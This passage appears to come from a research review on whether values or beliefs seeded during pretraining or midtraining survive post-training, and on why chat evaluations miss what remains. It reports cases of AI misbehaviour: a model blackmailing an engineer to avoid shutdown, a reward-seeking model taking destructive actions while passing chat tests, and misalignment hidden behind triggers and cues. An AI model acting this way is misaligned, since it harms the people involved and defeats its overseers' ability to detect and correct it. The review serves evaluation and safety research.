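The effect may also have been narrow from the start. The documents describe an AI choosing between two courses of action, and a model could learn which course such documents favor without learning anything about how to treat a user. Tice's own alignment documents had little lasting effect on broader personality traits. Scores on the chat and agent tests from before post-training would help settle this, but OpenAI's post does not give any, so we can't compute a retention ratio. The fading with distance doesn't settle it either, because if training shrank every effect by the same factor, the effects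 that started small would be the first to become undetectable.

Finally, the tests may have missed content that was still there. A seeded model has little room to improve when scores are already high. The researchers also warn that such documents might make a model better at recognizing evaluations, which would raise its scores without changing its conduct elsewhere. Some content appears only when the prompt contains the right cue. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the model rarely gave bad advice under a plain system prompt but did so much more often when the system prompt included an invented marker word.

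### A motive overturned by 2% of the examples

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, by Baines, Bostock and colleagues, studies the question using a seeded motive. In an invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. Under a set of rules called the *Charter*, the clerk excludes crews that lack the necessary skill or specialty or have already made three voyages that week. It then picks the remaining crew with the fewest voyages that year, using further rules to break ties and ignoring price. Under the rival motive, *Coin*, the clerk picks the crew with the lowest total quote to maximize profit.

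The largest model in the study was GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters. The experimenters midtrained one copy of its base version on memos, incident reports, blog posts and similar documents about clerks who follow the Charter. These documents contained 47.5 million tokens, and the model went through them four times, for a total of 190 million. Another copy received documents about profit-maximizing clerks, and a control copy received only ordinary text. All three copies then had 100 million tokens of general instruction tuning, followed by 8,192 examples of the dispatch task. The Charter and Coin favored the same crew in every example, so the examples taught the task without showing the motive behind it.

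Real training data often has this ambiguity. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and its scores could not show the mistake until someone moved the coin.

Baines and colleagues tested the models on voyages where the two motives favor different crews, their equivalent of moving the coin. The Charter crew cost on average about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew. The Charter model chose the Charter crew 90% of the time, compared with 37% for the control and 5% for the Coin model. They then repeated the last training stage after changing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) so that the clerk violated the Charter by picking the cheapest crew. The Charter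 model's rate of choosing the Charter crew fell to 13%.

Those 164 examples also cut the control's rate from 37% to 5%, so the gap due to seeding shrank from 53 points to 8. The table gives the same comparison for three models and both motives. Each cell shows how often the seeded model and the control chose the crew that the seeded motive favors.

| Model | Seeded motive | Ambiguous examples only: seeded / control | With 2% opposing examples: seeded / control | Gap in points |
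|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Charter | 65% / 22% | 9% / 8% | 43 → 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Charter | 75% / 43% | 5% / 10% | 32 → −5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Charter | 90% / 37% | 13% / 5% | 53 → 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Coin | 81% / 69% | 26% / 28% | 12 → −2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Coin | 84% / 47% | 17% / 11% | 37 → 6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Coin | 92% / 55% | 46% / 9% | 37 → 37 |

In five of the six rows, little of the gap remains. The GLM Charter model kept somewhat more of its gap in log-odds than in percentages, since its odds of choosing the Charter crew were still nearly three times the control's. In the last row, the seeded model fell from 92% to 46%, but the unseeded control fell just as far, so the Coin documents lost none of their effect relative to the control, though Baines and colleagues present the seeded model's fall as another motive overridden. Each cell comes from a single training run, so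 this exception may be due to chance.

The result is less surprising than the 2% figure makes it seem. Under the persona selection model, an example that is equally probable under both motives doesn't change the odds between them. The 8,028 ambiguous examples therefore carried no information about the motive, and all 164 informative ones favored the same side. Counting evidence doesn't explain everything, though. When the experimenters used a mixture with 10% of examples favoring the Charter and 10% favoring Coin, the two sides should have canceled out and left the seeded motive dominant, but this mixture also removed most of the benefit of midtraining. Demonstrations of the actual choice seem to influence the model much more than documents about it.

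Training the Charter model on a billion tokens of documents instead of 190 million only raised its rate after the opposing examples from 13% to 17%.

### When a model endorses one motive and acts on another

Baines and colleagues also put chat questions to the GLM Charter model trained on ambiguous examples and to its counterpart trained with 2% opposing examples. They gave both models a multiple-choice quiz on the Charter's rules and asked them to explain how they would choose a crew. They checked whether the fictional rules leaked into advice about real situations, such as choosing between two equally qualified nurses. Other questions set rules against profit, such as whether a supplier who is owed the next order under a fairness policy should get it when another is cheaper. The two models gave nearly identical results. A default chat evaluation would not have distinguished them, although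 one follows the Charter nine times out of ten and the other about one time in eight.

Here, chat questions overstate how much the seeded motive governs the model's behavior. The printer example had the opposite error, where a bland answer hid a preference. The models could still recite the rules, which is unsurprising because nothing in the later training contradicted them as facts. The results from the questions about rules and profit are more troubling, because those questions appear to test motive but still failed to detect the change.

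To check whether the Charter motive was intact and only needed a reminder, the experimenters told Gemma 3 27B during the test to act as an AI dispatcher or to follow the Charter, which they mentioned only by name. Neither reminder significantly increased Charter choices. Listing all the rules in the prompt did, but the model may simply have been following the prompt.

As the experimenters raised the Charter crew's price, the GLM model trained on ambiguous examples kept choosing that crew, while the model trained with opposing examples chose it less and less. A test with only small price differences would therefore have made the two models look more alike than they were.

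The mismatch also appeared in written reasoning. Baines and colleagues used a version of Gemma 4 that can reason before answering, and replaced the supervised task examples with RL on the same ambiguous task. Without reasoning, the Charter model ended only 8 points above the control, and both usually chose the cheapest crew. With reasoning, the Charter model had a moderate lead before RL, which shrank slightly after it. In its reasoning, the model often used the Charter's criteria to narrow down the crews, and sometimes quoted phrases it had seen only in midtraining, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Either way, the seeded text was still available to the model while it was choosing, but did not decide the outcome.

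Such a gap can hide bad conduct as well as exaggerate good conduct. Baines and colleagues point to Hacker-Opus, a model that other researchers trained to seek reward. It took destructive actions to get reward, but it was indistinguishable from an ordinary reference model in chat evaluations.

The experimenters also trained models on examples that all followed the Charter, but in which only five of its seven rules for choosing a crew ever decided the outcome. The seeded GLM model then followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for the control. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents therefore had a modest effect of their own.

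In another setting, the documents described "Python 4", a fictional programming language. After midtraining and instruction tuning, the experimenters fine-tuned the models on coding examples that used four of the language's unusual rules, and measured how often the models followed four others. In one version, larger models received more seeded text. Use of the other four rules then fell from 48% to 9% in a 12-billion-parameter model, from 60% to 24% in a 31-billion-parameter model and from 75% to 50% in GLM-4.5-Air. The control models almost never followed these rules, so the shares retained are about 0.20, 0.41 and 0.67. Either model size or the extra text could explain why the larger models retained more. When all three received the same amount of seeded text, the shares were 0.22, 0.53 and 0.26, with no steady trend with size.

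### Cases in which seeded effects lasted

Anthropic's positive results began with a safety failure in a fictional test, in which a model with access to a company's email learns that it faces shutdown and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed that person in up to 96% of trials, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of the research. In the full technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this behavior mainly to pretraining. Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted mostly of chat without tools. They argue that when the model had to act as an agent, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining.

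This would be a clear case of pretrained content that chat evaluations miss, and some evidence supports it. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its alignment post-training on a smaller model, the rate of misconduct fell slightly and then leveled off, so the post-training probably didn't cause the misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in a sabotage scenario when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. But the evidence is indirect, because nobody pretrained a comparable model without the stories.

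Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change those expectations. They trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about admirable AI characters. After a small amount of ordinary chat training, the model blackmailed in 19% of trials, compared with 65% without the documents. The stories were not written to target blackmail or the other test scenarios.

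To test whether the benefit would last, Anthropic gave four versions of a small Claude model the same RL in environments aimed at harmlessness. It reports that the versions that started out better aligned remained so throughout. Two of the three seeded versions had also had high-quality chat training related to harmlessness or Claude's values, so only the third isolates the effect of the documents. Because the RL reinforced what the documents taught, the result shows that seeding can add to later safety training, but not that its effect would survive long training on mathematics and code.

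In these experiments, unlike in the dispatch task, models' stated values correlated with their behavior. Among models trained on different sets of constitution documents, those whose answers about their values agreed more with the constitution also blackmailed less. However, Kutasov and colleagues got different answers when they asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", even from Claude Opus 4.5. The model had learned what the character believes but did not fully speak as that character.

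In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents can determine what a model learns from later examples. They midtrained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by affordability, and the other's by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the affordability copy favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the other copy took more pro-American positions on political questions.

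Li and colleagues then applied the method to agent tasks like the blackmail test. Midtraining on documents about a set of principles, followed by fine-tuning on conversations that fit them, cut misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3 32B. Fine-tuning alone, even on conversations that included written reasoning, left it at 48% and 14%. Midtraining alone also fell far short of the combined result, so most of its effect appeared only after later training, much as in Minder's experiment with persona binding. The advantage of midtraining shrank as the fine-tuning data grew, and with enough reasoning examples, Qwen3 reached almost zero misconduct without it. They take this as a sign that midtraining might add little to heavy reasoning training, although the test can't show a remaining difference when models with and without midtraining both score near zero.

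Baines and colleagues repeated both experiments. For the cheese experiment, they checked whether midtraining and fine-tuning did more together than the sum of their separate effects. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, and the signs indicate whether it had midtraining (M) and cheese fine-tuning (F), the test is whether

T(+M, +F) − T(−M, +F) − T(+M, −F) + T(−M, −F) > 0.

The result was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases (six models, two values each), marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. The documents often shifted the models' values, but in some models they shifted them just as much without the cheese examples.

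For the agent tasks, the researchers reversed some of the fine-tuning examples so that they opposed the principles. With none reversed, Qwen2.5 misbehaved in 6% of cases with midtraining and 44% without. With 2% reversed, the rates were 31% and 65%. Baines and colleagues stress the midtrained model's rise from 6% to 31% and conclude that midtraining protects less than Li and colleagues had reported. But the gap between the two models narrowed only from 38 points to 34, whereas in the dispatch task it nearly closed when 2% of the examples opposed the principles. This is probably because the other 98% of the examples supported the seeded principles in the agent tasks but favored neither side in the dispatch task.

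Experiments on concern for animals gave more mixed results. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,500 documents that presented animal welfare as part of competent decision-making. On 26 questions graded by another model, it scored 77%, against 40% for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs about animals. After fine-tuning on 2,500 unrelated examples, the document-trained model scored 48% and the other 42%. After 5,000, both scored 52%.

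The comparison model was also trained on animal welfare, so these figures compare documents with dialogues and don't measure how much of the seeding persisted. The same paper included a better control, a model trained on documents about urban density. The model trained on documents about animals scored higher than this control on compassion toward humans, both before and after unrelated fine-tuning, so some of the effect lasted.

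Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results were less durable than Tice's because they added the documents to a model that was already an assistant. That may be part of the reason, but ordinary SFT still greatly reduced the compassion scores in another of their experiments, which started from a base model.

The subject of the later training also made a difference. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started from a midtrained model that scored 60% on the English questions. It scored 36% after SFT on general helpfulness data and 65% after the same amount of SFT on coding data. The increase from 60% to 65% was not significant. They had no unseeded control, so helpfulness training may lower any model's score, for example by making its answers shorter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had found that general fine-tuning slightly raises the score of an unseeded base model, which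 makes that explanation less likely, though they used other data and an earlier version of the test.

### What could explain the disagreement

The results most likely differ because of how the seeded content relates to the later training. The effects lasted or grew when later examples supported the documents, as in the work of Kutasov and Li, and mostly disappeared when the only informative examples opposed them, as in the dispatch task. OpenAI's result is harder to explain this way, because mathematics and coding don't obviously conflict with good behavior, and coding SFT didn't lower the compassion score.

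Reinforcement learning itself may weaken seeded content, but the evidence is inconsistent. Seawell and colleagues found lower scores after RL than after SFT, even on coding data, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that SFT reduced compassion and RL did not. Both studies used short RL runs on small models, so they provide little evidence about training on OpenAI's scale.

OpenAI and Anthropic also used different kinds of documents. OpenAI's came from Tice and describe various AI systems, many of them fictional, while Anthropic's discuss Claude by name and explain why it behaves as it does. A model can learn how AI characters in stories behave without treating itself as one of them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found larger effects when their documents linked compassion to AI assistants. Worked examples also help. In the dispatch task, Charter documents that applied the rules to a case raised Gemma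 3 12B's Charter choices from 22% to 65%, while documents that only described the rules raised them to 37%. The amount of text is a less likely explanation, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and Anthropic's largest sets were similar in size.

The choice of test probably explains some of the disagreement too. Anthropic measured blackmail in a model that did it 65% of the time without the documents, which left a lot of room for improvement. Blackmail was also one of the few tests on which OpenAI's alignment documents gave a better result than its misalignment documents, so the two companies' findings are closer than their summaries suggest. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a 2026 forum post, tested persistent pressure by having an auditing model spend five turns trying to make the tested model violate a given trait, changing its approach as it went. Midtraining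 helped on most of the alignment tests but not all.

None of these studies gave the same reasoning training to models trained on Anthropic's documents and models trained on Tice's, then compared their scores on the same agent tasks before and after. Until someone does, it will be hard to say how much of OpenAI's negative result came from the reasoning training and how much from the documents.

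## Why ordinary chat questions can miss what remains

In the dispatch task, chat answers made a seeded motive look stronger than it was. A default chat evaluation can also make the opposite error and miss content that remains, because of which questions evaluators choose or how they sample and score the answers.

### Questions close to the training data

Developers write post-training data for the requests they expect, and evaluators tend to ask the same kinds of questions. Post-training changes the answers to these questions most, so a good score on them is weak evidence about other requests. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on prompts much like their blackmail test, it blackmailed less often but did no better on a held-out alignment assessment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic,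 who studied models that had learned to cheat during training and then misbehaved more widely. Safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misconduct to zero in chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained in some agent tasks.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found a gap of this kind in racial stereotypes learned during ordinary pretraining. They compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. Direct prompts asked how far the model agreed that "black" goes with negative traits, guilt or weapons. Indirect prompts asked it to match the words "black" and "white" with pairs such as "wallet" and "revolver", without mentioning race. Post-training cut biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1% on the direct prompts but raised them from 64.1% to 91.4% on the indirect prompts, where an unbiased model would score about 50%.

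The researchers think the post-trained model reads the two words as colors in the indirect task, so its training against racial bias has no effect there. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the biased share was 38.5%. In the smaller 8-billion-parameter model, replacing the activations for the two words with activations from a text plainly about race lowered the biased share from 97.3% to 71.2%.

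An evaluator who used only the direct prompts would have concluded that post-training had removed most of the stereotype. But the indirect test doesn't reliably show how much of the stereotype remains from pretraining either. Bias on that test rose above the base model's level, so post-training did more than preserve an existing association. And if the model does read "black" as a color, some of the measured bias may come from the color's negative connotations.

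### Conditional misalignment

Experiments on *emergent misalignment* show most clearly that a behavior can disappear from answers to ordinary questions and remain elsewhere. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, also tends to misbehave on unrelated topics, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Mixing benign examples into the training data seems to prevent this, and training on benign examples afterwards seems to reverse it. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether these remedies remove the behavior or only confine it to prompts that resemble the bad data. They call the confined form *conditional misalignment*.

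In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe, 10%, 20% or 30% of the set, contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other recipe was safe. The researchers then asked the models eight open-ended questions that earlier work had used to detect emergent misalignment, each in an ordinary version and a version with a nautical or fish-related detail. For example, "How do I make a quick buck?" became "How do I make a quick buck in the maritime industry?"

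In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with helpful, harmless chat answers in varying proportions. The cue was a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The questions stayed the same and were unrelated to programming. In both experiments, they sampled 100 answers per question and used another model to score each answer for alignment and coherence.

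| Model and training data | Questions | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous recipes | Making a quick buck | 0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous recipes | Guests for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous recipes | Feeling bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | All eight | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | All eight | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
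| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | All eight | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | All eight | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The insecure-code results are strong. Even when 90% of its training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and the cue raised the rate to one in four. The fish results are weaker. With 100 answers per question, a rate of 1.4% represents a handful of answers at most, and the table shows three questions selected from the eight. The separation was also less clean in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

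To test whether later training removes misalignment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 benign chat examples. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o's misalignment on the plain questions was close to zero. With the coding prompt it was 0.41%, about ten times as high, though most of that came from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o scored 0% with the same prompt. The plain questions therefore missed some remaining misalignment, but only a small amount. Earlier work had found misaligned answers in up to 65% of cases when models without benign training were given prompts resembling the code data, so the benign examples removed nearly all of the misalignment, even with the coding prompt. Far more remained when the insecure code and benign examples were mixed during training.

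Two changes to the training data weakened the effect in some models. These experiments used *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompts openly ask for the bad behavior so that the model will not show it when nobody asks. When the researchers tested GPT-4.1 with the training prompt, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. Adding written reasoning to the training answers cut the rate from 6.3% to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V3.1 but did not lower it in Qwen3-32B. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, usually with reasoning, so it may produce less masking than these experiments suggest, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test it.

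All of these models had been post-trained as assistants before the experimenters fine-tuned them on bad data. The study therefore shows how training can mask a behavior, but does not measure whether anything survives from pretraining. A belief from pretraining has to survive all of post-training, which usually uses far more than 10,000 examples.

### How averages dilute a rare behavior

If a behavior depends on context, its overall rate is an average over contexts,

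r = Σ_c w_c · r_c,

where w_c is the share of prompts that belong to context c and r_c is the rate of the behavior there. Suppose the claim about Kestrel printers affects the assistant only when a prompt reads like a repair-shop diary, that one prompt in 10,000 does, and that the assistant then recommends Kestrel unasked half the time. The overall rate is 0.0001 × 0.5, or one answer in 20,000. An evaluator who samples 800 prompts from ordinary traffic has only an 8% chance of including even one diary. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 5,000 such recommendations daily.

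Taking more samples doesn't help if the test never includes the context (w_c = 0). More generally, Kaur (2026) states in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that without some assumption linking the test prompts to real use, a clean test result places no upper limit on how often the behavior occurs in real use.

Broad tests can miss narrow behaviors even when the context that triggers them is fairly common. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four assistants of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 answers in which sharing or keeping data was appropriate, such as research data that others might need to check a result. The models then gave bad advice on 12 to 31% of questions about sensitive personal data, up from at most 2.4% before fine-tuning. On the eight emergent-misalignment questions, their rates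 of misaligned answers stayed below 1%.

An average over questions can mislead in the same way. In the insecure-code mixtures, GPT-4o's average misalignment under the coding prompt rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. In *Layer of Truth*, when 10% of the later training text was false, the models still preferred the true answers on average, but they had switched to preferring the false answer on some of the poisoned questions.

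The brand preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted had no trigger, so a default chat evaluation could have caught them with a question about the right pair of brands. Their gibberish attack did need a trigger, and it survived post-training even when attack documents made up only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens. Whether ordinary chat questions can reveal seeded content therefore depends largely on whether the training text or post-training taught the model to respond differently to some prompts.

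### Answers that conceal probabilities

A written answer shows only one of the answers the model might have given. Evaluators often make this limitation worse by using *greedy decoding*, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. If the planted answer has a probability of 40% and the alternative 60%, greedy decoding produces the alternative every time.

Sampling shows more. If each answer reveals the content with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent answers does so is

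1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each answer has a 1% chance of revealing what remains, a single answer will almost certainly look clean, but 128 answers will include a revealing one 72% of the time. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to *unlearning*, training meant to make a model forget chosen content. They tried several methods of removing facts about invented authors from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. After one common method, a single sampled answer revealed the fact for 21% of questions, while the most revealing of 128 answers did so for 75%.

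*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports the same pattern for harmful requests, with repeated sampling eventually drawing a harmful answer to many more of them than a single try would suggest. To avoid drawing thousands of answers, the paper uses *importance sampling*. The experimenter samples from an altered, less safe version of the model, which often produces harmful answers, and then weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

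### Answers that evaluators throw away

Evaluators usually remove some answers before computing how often a behavior occurs. Dubiński and colleagues excluded answers that were mostly code or recipes, then answers their judge model rated as incoherent, then refusals. This was reasonable, since an irrelevant recipe is not evidence of bad intentions. But a cue that brings back a behavior may also bring back the format in which the model learned it, so a filter can remove some of the answers the experimenter wants to study.

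Two common ways of handling refusals lead to different errors. Suppose an assistant declines to compare printers in 560 of 800 answers. If the evaluator drops the refusals, only 240 answers remain, and finding no planted claim in 240 answers is much weaker evidence than finding none in 800. If the evaluator counts the refusals as free of the claim, a preference that appears in 20% of the other answers becomes 6% of the total. The refusals may even reflect the planted preference themselves, if the seeded model declines to recommend Dunmore more often than Kestrel. An evaluator can guard against these errors by reporting how many answers fell into each category, for both the seeded model and the control.

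Unclear answers are not always a serious problem. In *Layer of Truth*, typically 25 to 35% of written answers matched neither the true nor the false option. That share hardly changed as the experimenters increased the amount of false text, while false answers rose from under 10% to over 55%, so dropping the unclear answers would not have concealed the shift.

### What zero hits can rule out

Suppose an evaluator asks eight questions 100 times each, as Dubiński and colleagues did, and none of the 800 answers shows the behavior. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no hits is (1 − p)^800. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5% solves

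(1 − p)^800 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/800) ≈ 0.37%.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on a rate at about 3/n after n trials without a hit. With zero hits in 800 trials, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 0.4%, which is the rate GPT-4o showed under the coding prompt after 10,000 benign examples.

The limit is higher if answers to the same question resemble each other, as they usually do. Kaur uses the standard correction, the design effect,

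D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between them. For 100 answers per question and a modest correlation of 0.1, D is 10.9. The 800 answers then carry about as much information as 73 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 4%. If every question always drew the same kind of answer, the evaluator would have eight observations in effect and could rule out only rates above 31%. The correction is approximate, and it matters when the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about questions that were not in the test, which is nearly always the aim. For a fixed budget, many questions with few answers each are usually better than few questions with many.

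Comparing two models takes even more data. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate with 80% reliability requires about 3,700 prompts per model. The same reasoning applies to a persistence experiment that compares a seeded assistant with a control, so a null result from a few hundred chat questions is only weak evidence against a small remaining effect.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, partly address this limit. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the behavior. The highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of prompts increases, so they can extrapolate from a small test to one up to a thousand times larger. The forecast assumes that the later prompts are of the same kind as the tested ones, so it would not have predicted the effect of a fishing trip from questions about other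 trips.

### Building sets of paraphrases and cues

When experimenters suspect particular seeded content, they can write each question in two versions, one with a cue from the seeded documents and one without, and should keep the versions otherwise as similar as possible. Sun and colleagues matched their direct and indirect prompts for length, word order and answer format, and varied the order of the words, so that a difference in scores would be hard to attribute to anything but the directness of the question.

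A good set includes cues that resemble the seeded text to different degrees. For the printers, the closest would be sentences copied from the planted reviews, followed by paraphrases of them, then prompts that share only the genre (a repair-shop diary on some other subject) or only the topic (a question about office supplies). *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) similarly uses generic system prompts, paraphrases of the training-time prompt, and indirect prompts that evoke a persona to test for conditional misalignment after inoculation prompting.

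The set should also include prompts that seem irrelevant or even contrary, because models do not always separate contexts where a person would. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Given the answer format from training but no system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never said their name was Hitler. With the training-time prompt, they did so nearly every time. "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in many cases. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with a different training-time prompt, only that prompt and some rewordings of it brought the persona back. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, which used a marker word, system prompts that resembled the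 training-time ones similarly raised misalignment even without the marker.

Paraphrases can also separate the effect of meaning from that of particular words. Bakman and colleagues masked the words in their test questions one at a time and identified the 20 whose removal most changed the probability of the learned bad answers. They then had a model reword every question in three ways: as differently as possible, without any of the 20 words, and with those words kept. Rewording lowered the rate of bad answers, and keeping the 20 words mostly restored it. Even without those words, the rate stayed well above that of the original assistants, so the learned behavior depended on more than vocabulary.

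Evaluators who don't know what content was seeded can't write cues to match it. Dubiński and colleagues concede that an evaluator who had not seen the recipes would probably not think to ask about the sea. One option is to vary general features of the prompt systematically. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) does this for stereotypes by changing the place, the year, the style (direct or gossipy) and how similar the audience is to the speaker, while keeping the underlying choice the same. Tests for content from pretraining could also vary the document format, since Graf's planted preferences may have stayed tied to the plain-text format of the planted comments.

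Evaluators can also automate the search for failures. SURF, a tool from *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), starts from a written description of a failure, such as correcting users who have made no mistake. It tries prompts with many combinations of attributes and keeps returning to the combinations that produce the failure. It does not need access to the model's internals. Because the evaluator must first describe the kind of behavior to look for, SURF would probably miss an unexpected false belief about printers.

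### Hidden states as a guide to which prompts work

Wording alone is a poor predictor of which prompts bring a behavior back, so Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a better one in the model's activations in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 assistants, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on five sets of harmful advice under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." After fine-tuning, the smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the one used in training.

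The researchers tried 18 system prompts, including "You give bad advice", "You are an accountant" and "Answer as yourself". For each, they recorded the hidden state (the activations at one layer) at the last token before the model began its answer. They then compared it to the average hidden state across the fine-tuning examples using cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two directions agree. They measured similarity and behavior on different sets of questions, so the two could not match merely because they shared questions.

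The behavior came back with prompts that put the model in a state close to its training state. The rank correlation between hidden-state similarity and misalignment was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity between the texts of the prompts, as measured by a separate language model. The difference was much larger when the suppressed behavior was writing in capital letters, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.92 for hidden states and −0.24 and −0.19 for text. This is probably because "Do not write in uppercase" is worded similarly to the training-time prompt "You always capitalize your responses" but means the opposite, while a request to write like a town crier shares none of its words.

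Evaluators can use this calculation to rank thousands of candidate prompts with little compute, before sampling any answers. It requires access to the activations and a sample of the suspected training text to compute the average, so it can't be used when the content is unknown. The evidence comes from one model family and is correlational, because Kwon and colleagues did not change the hidden states to see whether the behavior changed too. They also did not test content learned in pretraining, although the same calculation would work with seeded documents in place of fine-tuning examples.

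### Whether enough searching finds something in any model

With enough cues, samples and paraphrases, an evaluator will get suspicious answers from any model, whatever its training. The unlearning results illustrate this. Reisizadeh and colleagues also tested a model that had never trained on the facts about the invented authors. It matched the right answer for 17% of questions with a single try and for 62% when the best of 128 tries counted, presumably through lucky guesses. The model that had supposedly forgotten the facts went from 21% to 75%, so most of its apparent leakage at 128 tries would have occurred without any memory of the facts.

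The control also makes it possible to measure what remained. The model that still knew the facts scored 29% with one answer and 89% with 128. The retention ratio, applied here to unlearning instead of post-training, is 0.31 for one answer and 0.47 for 128. By this measure, sampling more answers did uncover more retained knowledge, though much less than the raw scores suggest. After a different unlearning method, the model scored slightly below the control at both sample sizes, so these scores give no sign that it retained anything.

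The main answer to the objection is to run the same prompts on a control. Dubiński and colleagues did this with system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The prompts drew misaligned answers from models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt, but not from the original GPT-4.1 or a version trained on secure code. Kaur explains why a search's success rate is uninformative by itself. If a search finds a behavior in 90% of models seeded with it and 10% of controls, the odds that a model was seeded rise ninefold after a success and fall to a ninth after a failure. If the rate in controls is 85% instead, a success multiplies the odds by only 1.06.

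It also helps to fix the prompts, the scoring rule and the number of samples before looking at any results. An evaluator who tests 18 harmless prompts, each at the usual 5% level, has a 60% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The prompts in an adaptive search cannot be fixed in advance, but the evaluator can fix the procedure and the budget, then run the whole search separately on the seeded model and the control. Testing the control only on the prompts that worked best on the seeded model would be unfair, since some of those will have worked by luck. Drawing fresh samples from both models corrects for this luck. Kaur adds that a search in which each prompt depends on the last counts as one trial, however many prompts it uses, so a convincing comparison needs several independent searches.

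Outside researchers seldom have a matched control for a commercial model, but they can at least check how much a meaningless change to the prompt moves the score. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) measured how ten models' judgments shifted when a prompt mentioned a person's dialect, then replaced the dialect with a trivial preference. The trivial preference also shifted the scores, and the dialect effects were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large. Without that baseline, a reader would have attributed the whole shift to dialect.

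## Prefilling, many-shot prompts and other ways of drawing out hidden content

Post-training mostly teaches a model to answer a user's messages in a chat format. So besides rewording the question, an evaluator who suspects that an assistant still holds seeded content can write the start of the answer, fill the prompt with examples, let the model write the user's part, or drop the chat format altogether. All of these techniques except adding examples require control over the raw text that the model receives, which a chat window doesn't offer.

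### How each technique gets around the assistant's usual manner

Prefilling separates two probabilities that an ordinary question multiplies together. For a question x, an opening o and a claim c,

P(o, c | x) = P(o | x) × P(c | x, o).

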